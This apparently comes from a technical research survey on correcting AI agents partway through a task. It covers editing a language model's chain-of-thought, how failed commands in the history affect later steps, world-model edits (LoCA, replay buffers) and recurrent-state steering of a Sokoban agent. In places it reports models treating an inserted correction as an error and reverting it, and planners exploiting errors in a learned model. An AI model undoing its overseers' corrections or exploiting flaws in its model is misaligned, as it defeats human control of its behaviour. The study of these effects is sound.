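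The likely reason is that conclusions drawn from the old value remained. In one edited trace, Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning listed a file as "unlocked (don't touch)" and still included the old plan to lock the report. The edit also missed some statements, such as those that used a pronoun or covered several files, so leftover mentions of the old value may explain part of the result.

Swapped reasoning didn't always control the action. When the file's lock had switched once during the task, giving Qwen3-8B reasoning written for the other version still made it move the locked file more often, in 39 of 122 pairs instead of 4. The swap had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the locked file in 12 of 303 pairs instead of 7.

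Changing "the east door is open" to "the east door is locked" in the delivery robot's finished plan is therefore unlikely to be enough if the next line is still "take the east stairwell". The engineer should make the correction before the agent plans or, if the plan already exists, delete whatever followed from the old value and have the agent reason again. Mouseli and Moayedi didn't test this exact repair, but it combines fresh reasoning, which responded to new events, with replacing the whole reasoning, which changed the action.

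### Edits while the model is still reasoning

An agent that hasn't finished reasoning can examine an edit and reject it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the written reasoning of nine models on problems that all nine could solve. They inserted text such as a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact or an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia, then let the model continue. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after writing something like "wait" or "let me check". Early edits did more harm than later ones, and recovering from irrelevant or misleading text could more than triple the length of the reasoning.

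This helps if the inserted text is an error, but the same tendency could undo a deliberate correction. If the original request still describes the east door as open, the model may treat an inserted line that the door is locked as a mistake and change it back.

Hand-written edits to reasoning also seem to be a weak way to steer a decision. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that their effects were small and unstable compared with those of resampling, which means generating several continuations and keeping one that has the desired content. Removing a sentence can fail too, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. The paper therefore measures a sentence's resilience by the number of resamples needed before its content stops reappearing. It also found that a hint could continue to influence the reasoning after it was removed, which is another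 reason to delete an old fact together with anything the agent derived from it.

Models can also fail to use a correction that is openly presented as new information. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics and programming problems with a wrong or missing detail, and supplied the correct detail partway through. Accuracy dropped by up to 60% when the update came late. When the update came 30% of the way through, about 80% of the resulting errors were "self-doubt", the paper's term for failing to check the new information and work it in. Adding short guidance to the prompt fixed the problem on the two easier mathematics benchmarks, but only reduced it on competition mathematics and programming.

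Changes had more effect when they came earlier, both for the harmful edits in von Recum's experiments and for the useful updates in Wu's. This would make sense if the reasoning already written competes with new text.

### How an agent's own errors affect later steps

If the robot has already pushed the locked door, the failed attempt is in its history too, and models tend to continue the pattern they see there. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* isolates this effect with a task that requires no planning. The model has a list that assigns a number to each word. Each turn, it receives one word and adds that word's number to a running total. The researchers changed its earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured whether it updated the total correctly at turn 100.

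Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect when their history had no wrong answers, got worse as the share of wrong answers rose. The Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on didn't get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning contained no mention of those answers, which fits the finding from the file-lock task that the work done at the current step matters most.

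Other remedies had drawbacks. Asking the Gemma 3 models to check their earlier total helped at first, but the checks used up their context. Showing a model only the last few turns worked well, but it suits a running total better than a delivery round, where the message about the east door might be dropped first.

It is less clear how often this happens in realistic tasks. The researchers read annotated descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks). Because these figures are based only on descriptions, they don't show that the earlier errors caused the later ones.

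Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, looked at what a single failed command does. When an agent's command fails, its software normally adds the command and the error message to the prompt. The corrective gain of that record is

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o)),$$

where $C$ is the prompt before the attempt, $a$ is the failed command, $o$ is the error message, and $\oplus$ means adding text to the prompt. $G$ is positive if the record makes the model less likely to repeat the command. It was negative for all six models that Gumaan tested. Among four candidate commands, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

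Most of this came from the wording of the command and had little to do with the error message. When Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgment, 83% of the effect remained. The remedies that worked were the ones that dealt with the repeated text:

- Replacing the failed command with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.
- Preventing the model from writing the same string again also worked.
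- An instruction not to repeat the command did not help.
- Deleting the attempt and trying again multiplied exact repeats by 2.6, because it restored the prompt that had led to the failed command.

The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the copying effect weakened with size, so larger agents may be less prone to it.

The last result seems to contradict *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026), which recommends clearing the context before a retry. Fitting a model to results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, Yang estimated that the error rate per step was 7.1 times higher when a failed attempt was still in the prompt. If attempts were independent, 98.6% of tasks should have succeeded within three tries, but 81.2% did. Hard tasks tend to fail every time, which probably explains some of that gap. The two papers also agree that the failed text is a hazard and that the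 next attempt needs something new to work with. For the robot, a line such as "the east door did not open at 14:10" would be better than a full record of the failed push or no record.

An earlier error in the history can sometimes help an agent recover from a later one. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors within the same run and found that agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors, but from 76.0% when both errors were of the same type. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. These are correlations, and easier tasks probably allow both more recoveries and more completions.

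Recovery also seems to be rare in smaller agents. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B recovered from 18.74% of its erroneous steps on two tool-use benchmarks, and corrected every error in 14.19% of the runs that contained any. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents caught their own mistake in only about one run in seven when nothing was visibly broken. In 84.1% of failed runs, the final step looked correct on its own, so testing only that step would have missed the failure.

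### Replanning with a learned world model

A planner that searches through imagined rollouts doesn't follow a written plan, which may help it respond to a change, but how far it can respond depends on the length of its rollouts. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested this on sixteen simulated tasks for a robot arm. Their planner received an image of the finished task, imagined the results of many action sequences, and chose the sequence whose imagined states came closest to that image.

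In one condition, the planner saw only the first camera image and then planned from its own predictions. In the other, it took one step, observed the result and planned again:

| Length of rollout | Success from imagination alone | Success with feedback after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 23% | 30% |
| 30 steps | 36% | 52% |

Feedback added 7 percentage points with short rollouts and 16 with long ones. The longer rollouts required six times as much computation, but 30-step rollouts with feedback still reached 47% when computation was held equal.

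More accurate predictions wouldn't solve the problem of short rollouts. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts every outcome perfectly. With five-step rollouts, success still fell from 92% for targets five steps away to 41% for targets twenty steps away. The weakness is in how the planner scores action sequences. A good sequence may have to move away from the target first, for example to position the gripper before grasping. When the target is far beyond the end of the rollout, good and bad sequences also end up at similar distances from it.

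Suppose the delivery robot simulates five steps ahead and is twenty steps from the stairwells. None of its rollouts reaches the locked door, so correcting its information about the door cannot change how it ranks the routes. The edit has no effect until the robot is nearly there, and by then it has walked to the wrong end of the building. Observing the corridor after every step lets the robot track its position but doesn't help it choose a stairwell.

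Giving the planner a subgoal five steps ahead at each point helped much more, raising success from 30% to 76% with the same five-step rollouts and feedback. These subgoals came from an expert's run of the same episode, so the result is close to a best case, but it does suggest where to make a mid-task correction. If the robot works through a list of subgoals, the engineer should replace the ones that lead to the east stairwell, since a short-range planner will follow the list wherever it leads.

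### Returning to states the original policy can handle

Instead of planning all the way to the goal, a planner can try to reach a state from which the agent's existing policy can finish the job. Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Back on Track*, used this approach with robot policies whose weights they left untouched. From 200 recorded runs per task, labeled only as successes or failures, they trained a value function that measures how close the policy is to finishing:

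$$V(s) = (1-\gamma) + \gamma \min\{l(s),\, V(s')\}.$$

Here $l(s)$ is $-1$ if the task is complete in state $s$ and $+1$ otherwise, and $s'$ is the next state. Lower values are better, unlike those earlier in this report. A state from which the policy never succeeds has a value of 1, and a state $k$ steps before success has a value of $1 - 2\gamma^{k+1}$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value is about $-0.20$ at 50 steps before success and $-0.79$ at 10.

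The method works as follows:

1. The original policy acts while a monitor tracks the value, averaged over the last three steps.
2. If the value rises above a threshold, a planner searches imagined rollouts much as PlaNet does, but it starts from action sequences similar to what the policy would have done and looks for the lowest total value.
3. The robot carries out the first few actions, and then the original policy takes over again.

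In one run, the policy was supposed to open the middle drawer but reached for the top one. The planner moved the arm down, and the policy then opened the middle drawer by itself. This planner needs to look only a short way ahead because its score already accounts for what the policy will do afterward.

Across ten simulated tasks with altered starting positions, the planner raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. Crosby and colleagues paired each run with one that had the same starting conditions but no planner, and found that the planner fixed 369 runs that would have failed and broke 102 that would have succeeded. The monitor intervened in 94% of the runs that would have failed and 16% of those that would have succeeded. These figures imply that, when it intervened, the planner fixed a little under half of the failing runs and broke about three in ten of the successful ones. Some of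 the broken runs were due to errors in the world model, which on one task predicted that the gripper had grasped a thin wine bottle when it hadn't.

On a real robot opening a lunchbox, the success rate rose from 40% (120 runs) to 60% (50 runs). The monitor did not step in during 16 of the 50 runs, and all 16 succeeded. It stepped in during the other 34, and only 14 of those succeeded, so the difficulty was in making the correction rather than detecting that one was needed.

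This approach suits an agent that an edit has accidentally knocked off course, but it could be harmful when the edit is meant to change the route. The value function comes from runs of the old policy, and if the east door was open in those runs, states near that door will have good values. When the robot turns toward the west stairwell, the monitor may register a loss of progress and the planner may steer it back to the locked door. To avoid this, the engineer would have to retrain the value function on runs in which the door is locked.

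## Changing one part of the world model an agent plans with

If the delivery robot plans with a world model, the engineer can correct the model's prediction for the east door and let the planner find new routes. This correction should change the route from every office where the east stairwell used to be the quickest way up. A locality score would count all of those new routes as damage, so a high score after the edit can mean that the planner isn't using the correction.

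### One changed reward, seven changed actions

An agent moves along a row of nine cells, with an exit to the left of cell 1 and another to the right of cell 9. Leaving by the left exit gives a reward of 4, and leaving by the right exit gives a reward of 2. No other step gives a reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. From cell $s$, the left exit is $s$ steps away and the right exit is $10-s$ steps away, so heading left has a discounted return of $4 \times 0.9^{s-1}$ and heading right has a discounted return of $2 \times 0.9^{9-s}$. In cell 8 these are 1.91 and 1.80. The best move is therefore left in cells 1 to 8 and right in cell 9.

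Suppose the reward at the left exit changes to 1, and an engineer updates that one number in the world model. A planner can find the new values by working backward from the right exit. Cell 9 is worth 2. Cell 8 is one step further away, so it is worth $0.9 \times 2 = 1.80$, cell 7 is worth $0.9 \times 1.80 = 1.62$, and so on down to cell 2. In cell 1, taking the left exit is worth 1, which is more than the 0.86 from walking to the right exit.

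| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value before | 4.00 | 3.60 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 2.62 | 2.36 | 2.13 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| Best move before | left | left | left | left | left | left | left | left | right |
| Value after | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.46 | 1.62 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| Best move after | left | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | right |

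Changing one reward flips the action in seven of the nine cells. If a tester treats cell 1 as the edit's scope and expects the other eight cells to stay the same, a perfect planner gets a locality score of 12.5%, and an agent that ignores the edit gets 100%. The tester can't predict the right score from the size of the edit either. Lowering the left exit's reward to 3.8 should change no actions, and lowering it to 3 should change two.

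The backward pass needs only one sweep if every value starts at zero. Starting from the agent's old values takes longer. In cell 1, the edited model predicts a reward of 1 for leaving, but the stored value of cell 2 is still 3.60, so stepping right seems to be worth 3.24. That stored value is based on going back to cell 1 and leaving for a reward of 4. Until its values are updated, the agent walks back and forth between the two cells and earns nothing, which is worse than it would have done without the edit. Updating the old values in order from left to right takes seven sweeps to reach the new ones.

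### The LoCA test

In 2020, researchers built a test around this kind of change, with the same rewards of 4, 2 and 1. The local change adaptation test (LoCA), which van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, adapted from neuroscience experiments on planning in humans and animals, has three phases:

1. The agent trains throughout an environment with two exits that pay 4 and 2, until its learning has settled.
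2. The better exit drops to 1. The agent now starts every episode in a small zone around that exit, and a one-way boundary keeps it there until the episode ends.
3. The agent trains on the changed task from starting points everywhere. At regular intervals, the researchers pause training, start the agent about midway between the exits, and record how often it reaches the exit that pays 2 within a time limit.

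Confining the agent in phase 2 makes this a test of planning. An agent that could wander would eventually discover by trial and error that the other exit gives more reward, with or without a world model. An agent confined to the zone sees only that the nearby exit has become worse. To change its route from the middle of the environment, it has to combine the new reward with what it learned earlier about everywhere else.

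The score is the regret during phase 3,

$$\text{regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of runs that reach the better exit in test $i$ and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between tests. An agent that has already adapted in phase 2 has a regret of zero. A regret of 7,300 is equivalent to failing every test for 7,300 training steps and passing every test after that.

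On a small grid, a planner that learned a model and recomputed all of its values at each step had zero regret, even when it learned ten times more slowly. Sarsa, which learns action values directly from experience and has no world model, had a regret of 14,920. On Mountain Car, in which a cart with a weak engine has to get up a hill, Sarsa's regret was 7,300. The best version of MuZero, an agent that searches with a learned model and was state of the art on Atari games at the time, had a regret of 2,240. PlaNet has no score because it couldn't learn the original task.

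MuZero's result may be partly because parts of its model depend on its old policy. On the grid, a model that predicted one step ahead had a regret of 1,680, and one that predicted five steps ahead had a regret of 34,770, although the five-step model learned a single task faster. A five-step prediction includes the agent's usual actions over those steps, and here the agent usually walked toward the exit that used to give a reward of 4.

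Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test to pass or fail. An agent passes if it reaches a near-optimal return from starting points everywhere while it trains only inside the zone. PlaNet and DreamerV2, a later version of the agent in *Dream to Control*, both failed on a simulated two-jointed arm with two targets. The researchers traced failures like these to four causes:

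- The agent doesn't recompute its values. A grid planner that updated only the value of its current state never changed anything outside the zone, while one that updated randomly chosen states passed.
- The model's predictions assume the old policy, as in the five-step model.
- Stale data remain in the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which the agent trains its model. With the old data in place, DreamerV2 still overestimated the changed reward at the end of training.
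- The agent forgets the rest of the environment. When the researchers emptied the buffer at the moment of the change, DreamerV2 learned the new reward correctly, but its predictions everywhere else became wrong.

The failed grid planners mostly moved back and forth for a reward of 0, like the agent between cells 1 and 2. Sarsa did better because it kept walking to the reduced exit and collecting a reward of 1.

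Changing the buffer size to reduce one of the last two causes worsens the other, since a larger buffer keeps more stale data and a smaller one causes more forgetting. Both causes also affect models that an engineer edits by hand. If the agent continues to train after such an edit, a buffer full of episodes in which the left exit gave a reward of 4 will gradually undo it.

### Two ways to keep the rest of the model intact

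*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* avoids the dilemma by deleting old data only where new data arrive. Early in training, a network learns a distance between states that places states one action apart close together. When a new sample falls in a neighborhood that is already full, the method removes the oldest sample there. New experience from the zone thus replaces the outdated records there, and the data about the other exit stay in the buffer.

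With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a simpler planning agent all passed the LoCA test. DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 at the changed target, compared with about 2.5 when it kept all its old data. On Mountain Car, the simpler agent needed about 30,000 stored samples, but it failed with its best ordinary buffer, which held 4.5 million. These environments were easy, though, because random movement was enough to learn the distances, only rewards changed, and the arm could reach a target in about 25 actions.

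Partial models instead build the separation into the network. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024), the agent groups states by the rewards they give. In the paper's tests, this always produced three regions, one around each of the two exits and one for the rest. When a classifier detects a reward unlike any the agent has seen in a region, the agent deletes that region's old samples and retrains only that region's part of the model.

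Three separate models took three times the memory and running time of an ordinary agent, while a single model with three reward outputs took about the same as one. Both versions adapted much faster than local forgetting, although the paper shows the difference only as learning curves. They also did well when rewards were noisy and the changed zone became slippery. A locked door could be harder for this method, because the door changes where an action leads and may not produce an unusual reward.

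### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The LoCA results come from agents that are now several generations old. Most newer tests change how the whole environment responds to actions, so they are less direct evidence about local edits, but stale data are still a problem.

Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained DreamerV3 to control a simulated walking robot and then weakened its motors. They compared a buffer that kept everything, one that kept only the newest 10,000 steps, and one that kept a varied sample of past experience. These are the average returns after the change:

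| Motor strength | Everything | Newest 10,000 steps | Varied sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved permanently | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| Halved and restored repeatedly | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| Unchanged | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Deleting old data helps after a large permanent change and hurts if the old conditions return. An engineer who marks the east door as locked for the afternoon should keep the old records, because they will be correct again tomorrow. Local forgetting would probably help less with weakened motors than with a locked door, because weakened motors make every record in the buffer outdated at once, including those from places the agent hasn't revisited.

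Agents built on language models have had trouble with related tasks. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), 517 people outperformed five leading reasoning models on tasks that included detecting changes and planning in 43 small grid worlds. Those models are more than a year old, so the gap may have narrowed.

### Planners that exploit errors in the model

An agent that does plan with the edited model may instead choose a bad plan because the model overestimates it. The planner compares many plans and keeps the one with the best predicted outcome. The more plans it compares, the more likely it is to find one that the model wrongly predicts will do well.

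In the row of nine cells, suppose the edit to the left exit also makes the model predict a reward of 0.25 per step for standing still in cell 5. The predicted value of standing there forever is then $0.25/(1-0.9) = 2.5$, which is more than the reward at either exit. The planner walks to cell 5 from every cell except cell 9, stays there and receives no reward. The model still predicts 26 of its 27 rewards correctly (three actions in each of nine cells), and its average error is below 0.01.

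If the model instead predicted a loss of 0.25 for standing in cell 5, an error of the same size in the other direction, the plan would not change, because the planner had no reason to stand there anyway. The simulation lemma gives the same bound for both errors because the bound depends only on their size. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proposes a standard that distinguishes them, under which a model is safe if it never reverses the true ranking of policies. The model that overrates standing still would fail this standard, while one that doubled every reward would meet it despite its large errors.

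Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured the effect in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, using a task where an agent has to get through a door in a wall. The planner searched in rounds, much like PlaNet's, and the researchers carried out its current plan after every round. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted results kept improving. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

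The cause was a single systematic error in the training data. The camera images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions changed by only one. The model therefore underestimated how far actions would move the agent, and the planner chose actions that were too large. Further training on corrected positions raised success to 82% and lowered the share of lost problems from 52% to 5%. The same training on the original positions left success at 42% on a smaller set of problems, so the improvement came from the correction rather than the extra training.

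An engineer would have had trouble spotting this error beforehand. The model's loss on held-out data was normal, and the imagined endings of bad plans looked as realistic as those of good ones. Scores based on the predictions alone distinguished good plans from bad ones little better than guessing. Seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner stopped solving between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved before, while the other six lost at most 8%.

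Replanning helps a lot. The planner succeeded on 88% of the problems when it stopped each search after ten rounds and could plan a second time. For a single long search, Tian and colleagues added a small network that looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates the total movement that should connect them. Penalizing plans whose actions don't add up to that total raised success from 39% to 76% without correcting the model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) instead corrects the trajectories that the planner proposes and trains the model further on them. After an edit, it would make sense to run the planner first and check the predictions along the routes it now prefers, since random test inputs would probably miss the route that matters.

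Some edits reduce this risk by design. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, patch a learned reward model by lowering the reward around a chosen state. With one patch, the new reward is in essence

$$r'(s) = \max\!\Big(0,\; r(s) - \kappa\, e^{-\lVert z(s) - c \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where $z(s)$ is the network's internal description of state $s$, $c$ is the description of the state to correct, $\kappa$ is the largest reduction and $\sigma$ is the width of the patch. A state at distance $\sigma$ gets 61% of the reduction, and one at distance $3\sigma$ gets 1%. Before installing a patch, the method checks it against protected states from demonstrations, and rejects or narrows it if it lowers the reward there.

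Because patches only subtract from rewards, they can't create a false reward like the one in cell 5. They can still leave another overrated state as the new best option, and a policy trained on the patched rewards may learn to reach it. Checking the rewards of protected states is also a better locality test than comparing actions. In the two-exit row, every reward except the left exit's should stay exactly the same, even though most of the actions should change.

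### What each design has to recompute

How soon a correct edit changes behavior depends on what the agent uses to choose an action:

| Design | What it uses to act | What must be recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Plans afresh at each decision | The world model | Nothing beyond the next search |
| Cached value function | Stored values, often with a short search | The value of every state whose return depended on the edited part |
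| Policy trained on imagined rollouts | The policy network | The policy and the values that guide its training, using new rollouts |

A planner that starts afresh at each step can respond to a change in its world model on the next step. *JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this by updating only the part of a world model that predicts the results of actions, keeping the image encoder and reward predictor frozen. Over 500 episodes in each of eight changed environments, prediction error fell by 83% on average, and the best planning score rose from 0.267 to 0.678. Planning improved because the planner ranked the same kinds of plans more accurately. The method also beat a policy that had no world model but was allowed to learn from the true rewards.

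The search still has to extend far enough ahead, as Alrasheed and colleagues found with their robot-arm planner. In the two-exit row, five-step rollouts from cells 2 to 4 reach only the left exit, so the planner takes it.

Many planners add a stored value at the end of each rollout so that they don't have to search all the way to an exit. This saves computation but makes the planner rely on the old values again. In the row, the stored values of cells 1 to 7 all have to change before all seven actions are right. If only the value of cell 1 were corrected, the agent would still move left from cells 3 to 8.

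A policy that trains on imagined rollouts needs new ones after the edit, and these have to start in the right places. If they all start near the left exit, the policy may never learn what to do in cell 7. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), an agent that drove a small car needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to an isolated change in how the car responded. A direct edit would avoid the part of that time spent learning the change, but the policy would still need training.

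A correct model doesn't guarantee that this training will work. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3 on four small grid tasks in sequence and kept all the old data. In each of three runs, the world model still recognized success on the second task as well as before, but the policy's return on that task had dropped to between 0.25 and 0.51. Nijjer then froze the model and retrained only the policy in imagination. Dreamer's usual training method failed to restore the skill in all three runs. Training the policy to copy the best quarter of its imagined attempts restored it in all three, within 7,500 updates and without any new experience.

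The experiment used a small agent and only three runs, but the result suggests that an engineer should test the policy itself after an edit, even when the model's predictions are right. Copying may also work less well for teaching new behavior than for restoring a lost skill. A policy that has learned to go left from cell 2 would have to step right eight times in a row to reach the other exit, so even its best imagined attempts might all fail to get there.

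## Changing an agent's recurrent state

An edit to the recurrent state can change the agent's next action without any training, whereas even a correct edit to a world model may not change the agent's route until its policy is retrained. However, the network recalculates the recurrent state at every step, so the delivery robot may lose the correction before it reaches the turn to the stairwells.

### Why an edit fades, persists or spreads

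Suppose one number in the state, $h$, represents how strongly the agent expects the east door to be locked. At each step, the network updates it from its old value and the new observation $x_t$:

$$h_{t+1} = a\,h_t + b\,x_t.$$

An engineer adds 1 to $h$ once. If the observations are the same as they would have been without the edit, the term $b\,x_t$ is the same too, so the effect that remains after $k$ steps is $a^k$:

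| Multiplier $a$ | Effect after 10 steps | Effect after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | about 13,800 |

In a real network, the multiplier varies with the state and the observations. Most networks also limit large values, so an edit's effect can't grow forever.

With more than one number, an edit can also move. Take two numbers that the network updates by

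$$p_{t+1} = 0.1\,p_t, \qquad q_{t+1} = 0.9\,p_t + q_t.$$

If the engineer adds 1 to $p$, three steps later $p$ is only 0.001 higher than it would have been, but $q$ is 0.999 higher. Someone who checked only $p$ would think the edit had faded. Whether the robot changes its route depends on which number the rest of the network uses.

A short-lived edit can also have a lasting effect through the robot's actions. If the edit lasts just long enough to make the robot turn west, the robot sees a different corridor, and its later observations differ from those of the unedited run.

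### A single patch to a world model

In August 2026, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* tested whether a world model can carry a single edit forward by itself. In the simulation, two discs move around a square arena, bounce off the walls and sometimes collide. Each disc has two coordinates and two velocity components, so eight numbers describe the scene. A recurrent network with 192 numbers in its state learned to predict the motion. Half of its training runs included a sudden change to one velocity component.

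The edit changes one velocity component of one disc at step 7. The researchers built the patch as follows:

1. They ran the network on 1,024 histories in two versions, which differed only in whether the observation at step 7 included the new velocity. Subtracting one state from the other gave 1,024 differences of 192 numbers each.
2. They used singular value decomposition, a standard way to summarize a large table of numbers, to find the four directions that best account for these differences. These directions form the matrix $U_4$.
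3. They fitted a linear formula that takes the eight numbers for the scene and the requested change in velocity, and predicts how far to move along each direction. The four distances form the vector $c$.
4. For a new case, they added the patch to the state $z$ once, which gave $z^* = z + U_4 c$.

The patch has rank 4 because it always combines the same four directions. After adding it, the researchers let the network run for 12 more steps without new observations or further corrections. They then compared its predictions with what the simulator does after the same change in velocity.

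A case passed if five kinds of error stayed within preset limits. These included errors in the motion over the 12 steps and, as a check for leakage, errors at step 7 in the seven numbers that the edit should not have changed. To pass, a network had to succeed in at least 80% of cases where the discs stayed apart and at least 80% of cases where the original run included a collision. It also had to meet requirements for typical errors and controls. The collision cases tested whether an edit had its intended consequences, because changing one disc's velocity should also change where the other goes after they collide.

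On three networks used for development, patches of rank 1 and 2 failed, and rank 4 was the smallest that passed on at least two. Rank 3 was not among the options. The researchers then fixed the procedure and trained three new networks, again requiring at least two to pass:

| New network | Cases passed, no collision | Cases passed, collision |
|---|---|---|
| First | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| Second | 100% | 92.2% |
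| Third | 71.1% | 97.3% |

The first two networks passed, which satisfied the rule. Each network needed its own four directions, but the directions and formula fitted at step 7 also worked unadjusted at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9, again on two of the three networks.

A random patch of the same size failed on all three new networks. The other controls, which used no patch, a patch for the wrong disc, or a patch at the wrong time, also gave the results the researchers had specified in advance.

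The patch spread through the state within one step. In a linear approximation fitted to the network's update, only 1.6% of the patch's effect (measured by squared size) remained in the four directions after that step. The rest had moved into the other 188, much as the edit to $p$ moved into $q$. An engineer therefore probably couldn't undo the patch a few steps later by subtracting the same four amounts.

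Position edits failed as a test of the patches. The researchers shifted one coordinate of one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 and built patches in the same way. The predictions met the basic limits on all three development networks, but they also met them with a random patch and with no patch, so the result did not show whether the intended patch had any effect.

The error limits were probably too loose to test such small shifts. If a disc is 0.20 off course and otherwise moves as before, it stays 0.20 off course. By a rough calculation, ignoring that shift gives an error of at most 0.13 on the 12-step measure, below the limit of 0.29 for cases without a collision. A velocity error moves the disc further off course at every step. Ignoring the largest velocity change in the study gives an error of about 0.35, which exceeds the limit, but ignoring the next largest gives only about 0.18. The evidence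 that velocity edits succeed therefore comes mostly from the largest ones.

The researchers claim that moving the state along four directions is enough to start the intended prediction. They don't claim that the network's state is four-dimensional, that the directions correspond to physical quantities, or that no position edit could work. They limit the result to this kind of simulated scene. No agent acted in the scene, so the study doesn't show whether a planner would choose a better route after the patch.

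### Steering a Sokoban agent onto a longer route

Work on the puzzle game Sokoban tests routes. The player must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent agent that learned to play Sokoban by trial and error, without a separate world model. Its network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. In each layer, the state contains 32 numbers for every square of the board, so one can edit what the network represents about a single square.

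To find out what these numbers represent, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the 32 numbers for a square. One probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Both can also answer "never". For each answer $k$, a probe learns a vector $w_k$ of 32 numbers, and the researchers edited the state $g$ at a square by adding this vector:

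$$g' = g + w_k.$$

They built 200 levels with a short route and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without edits, the agent chose the short route. The researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of a similar size:

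| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random controls for the agent's route varied a lot, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. Some disturbances apparently make the agent take the longer route regardless of what they represent, so a success rate without a control would be hard to interpret.

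The researchers added the "never" vectors at every step of the episode and kept adding the direction vector until the agent had stepped onto the square or pushed the box off it. The 98.8% success rate therefore shows that this part of the state can control the route, but not that a single edit is enough. Without the "never" vectors, the success rate fell, especially for the agent's own route.

Success rates were lower on ordinary difficult levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tried to change individual moves in about 24,000 test cases. Editing the direction of a box had the requested effect 49.3% of the time. The rate was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. The corresponding rates for the agent's own direction were 7.1% and 20.7%.

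Some failures were sensible, because the agent did not make pushes that would obviously have trapped a box. The low figures for the agent's own direction may also reflect the choice of test cases. While the agent is pushing a box, the plan for the box largely determines where the agent steps. In the levels that Bush and colleagues built for the agent's route, however, the agent only had to choose how to walk to the boxes.

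### Path channels and plan extension kernels

A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains how the network builds its plan. Each of the 32 numbers, taken across the whole board, forms a map with one value per square. The paper calls this map a channel, and the three layers have 96 of them. In 59 of these, called path channels, the values represent future moves. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right.

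When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The number of channels erased therefore doesn't fully explain why erasing the path channels had a larger effect.

The network turns a few initial moves into a complete route:

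1. It raises the values of squares next to the boxes and targets.
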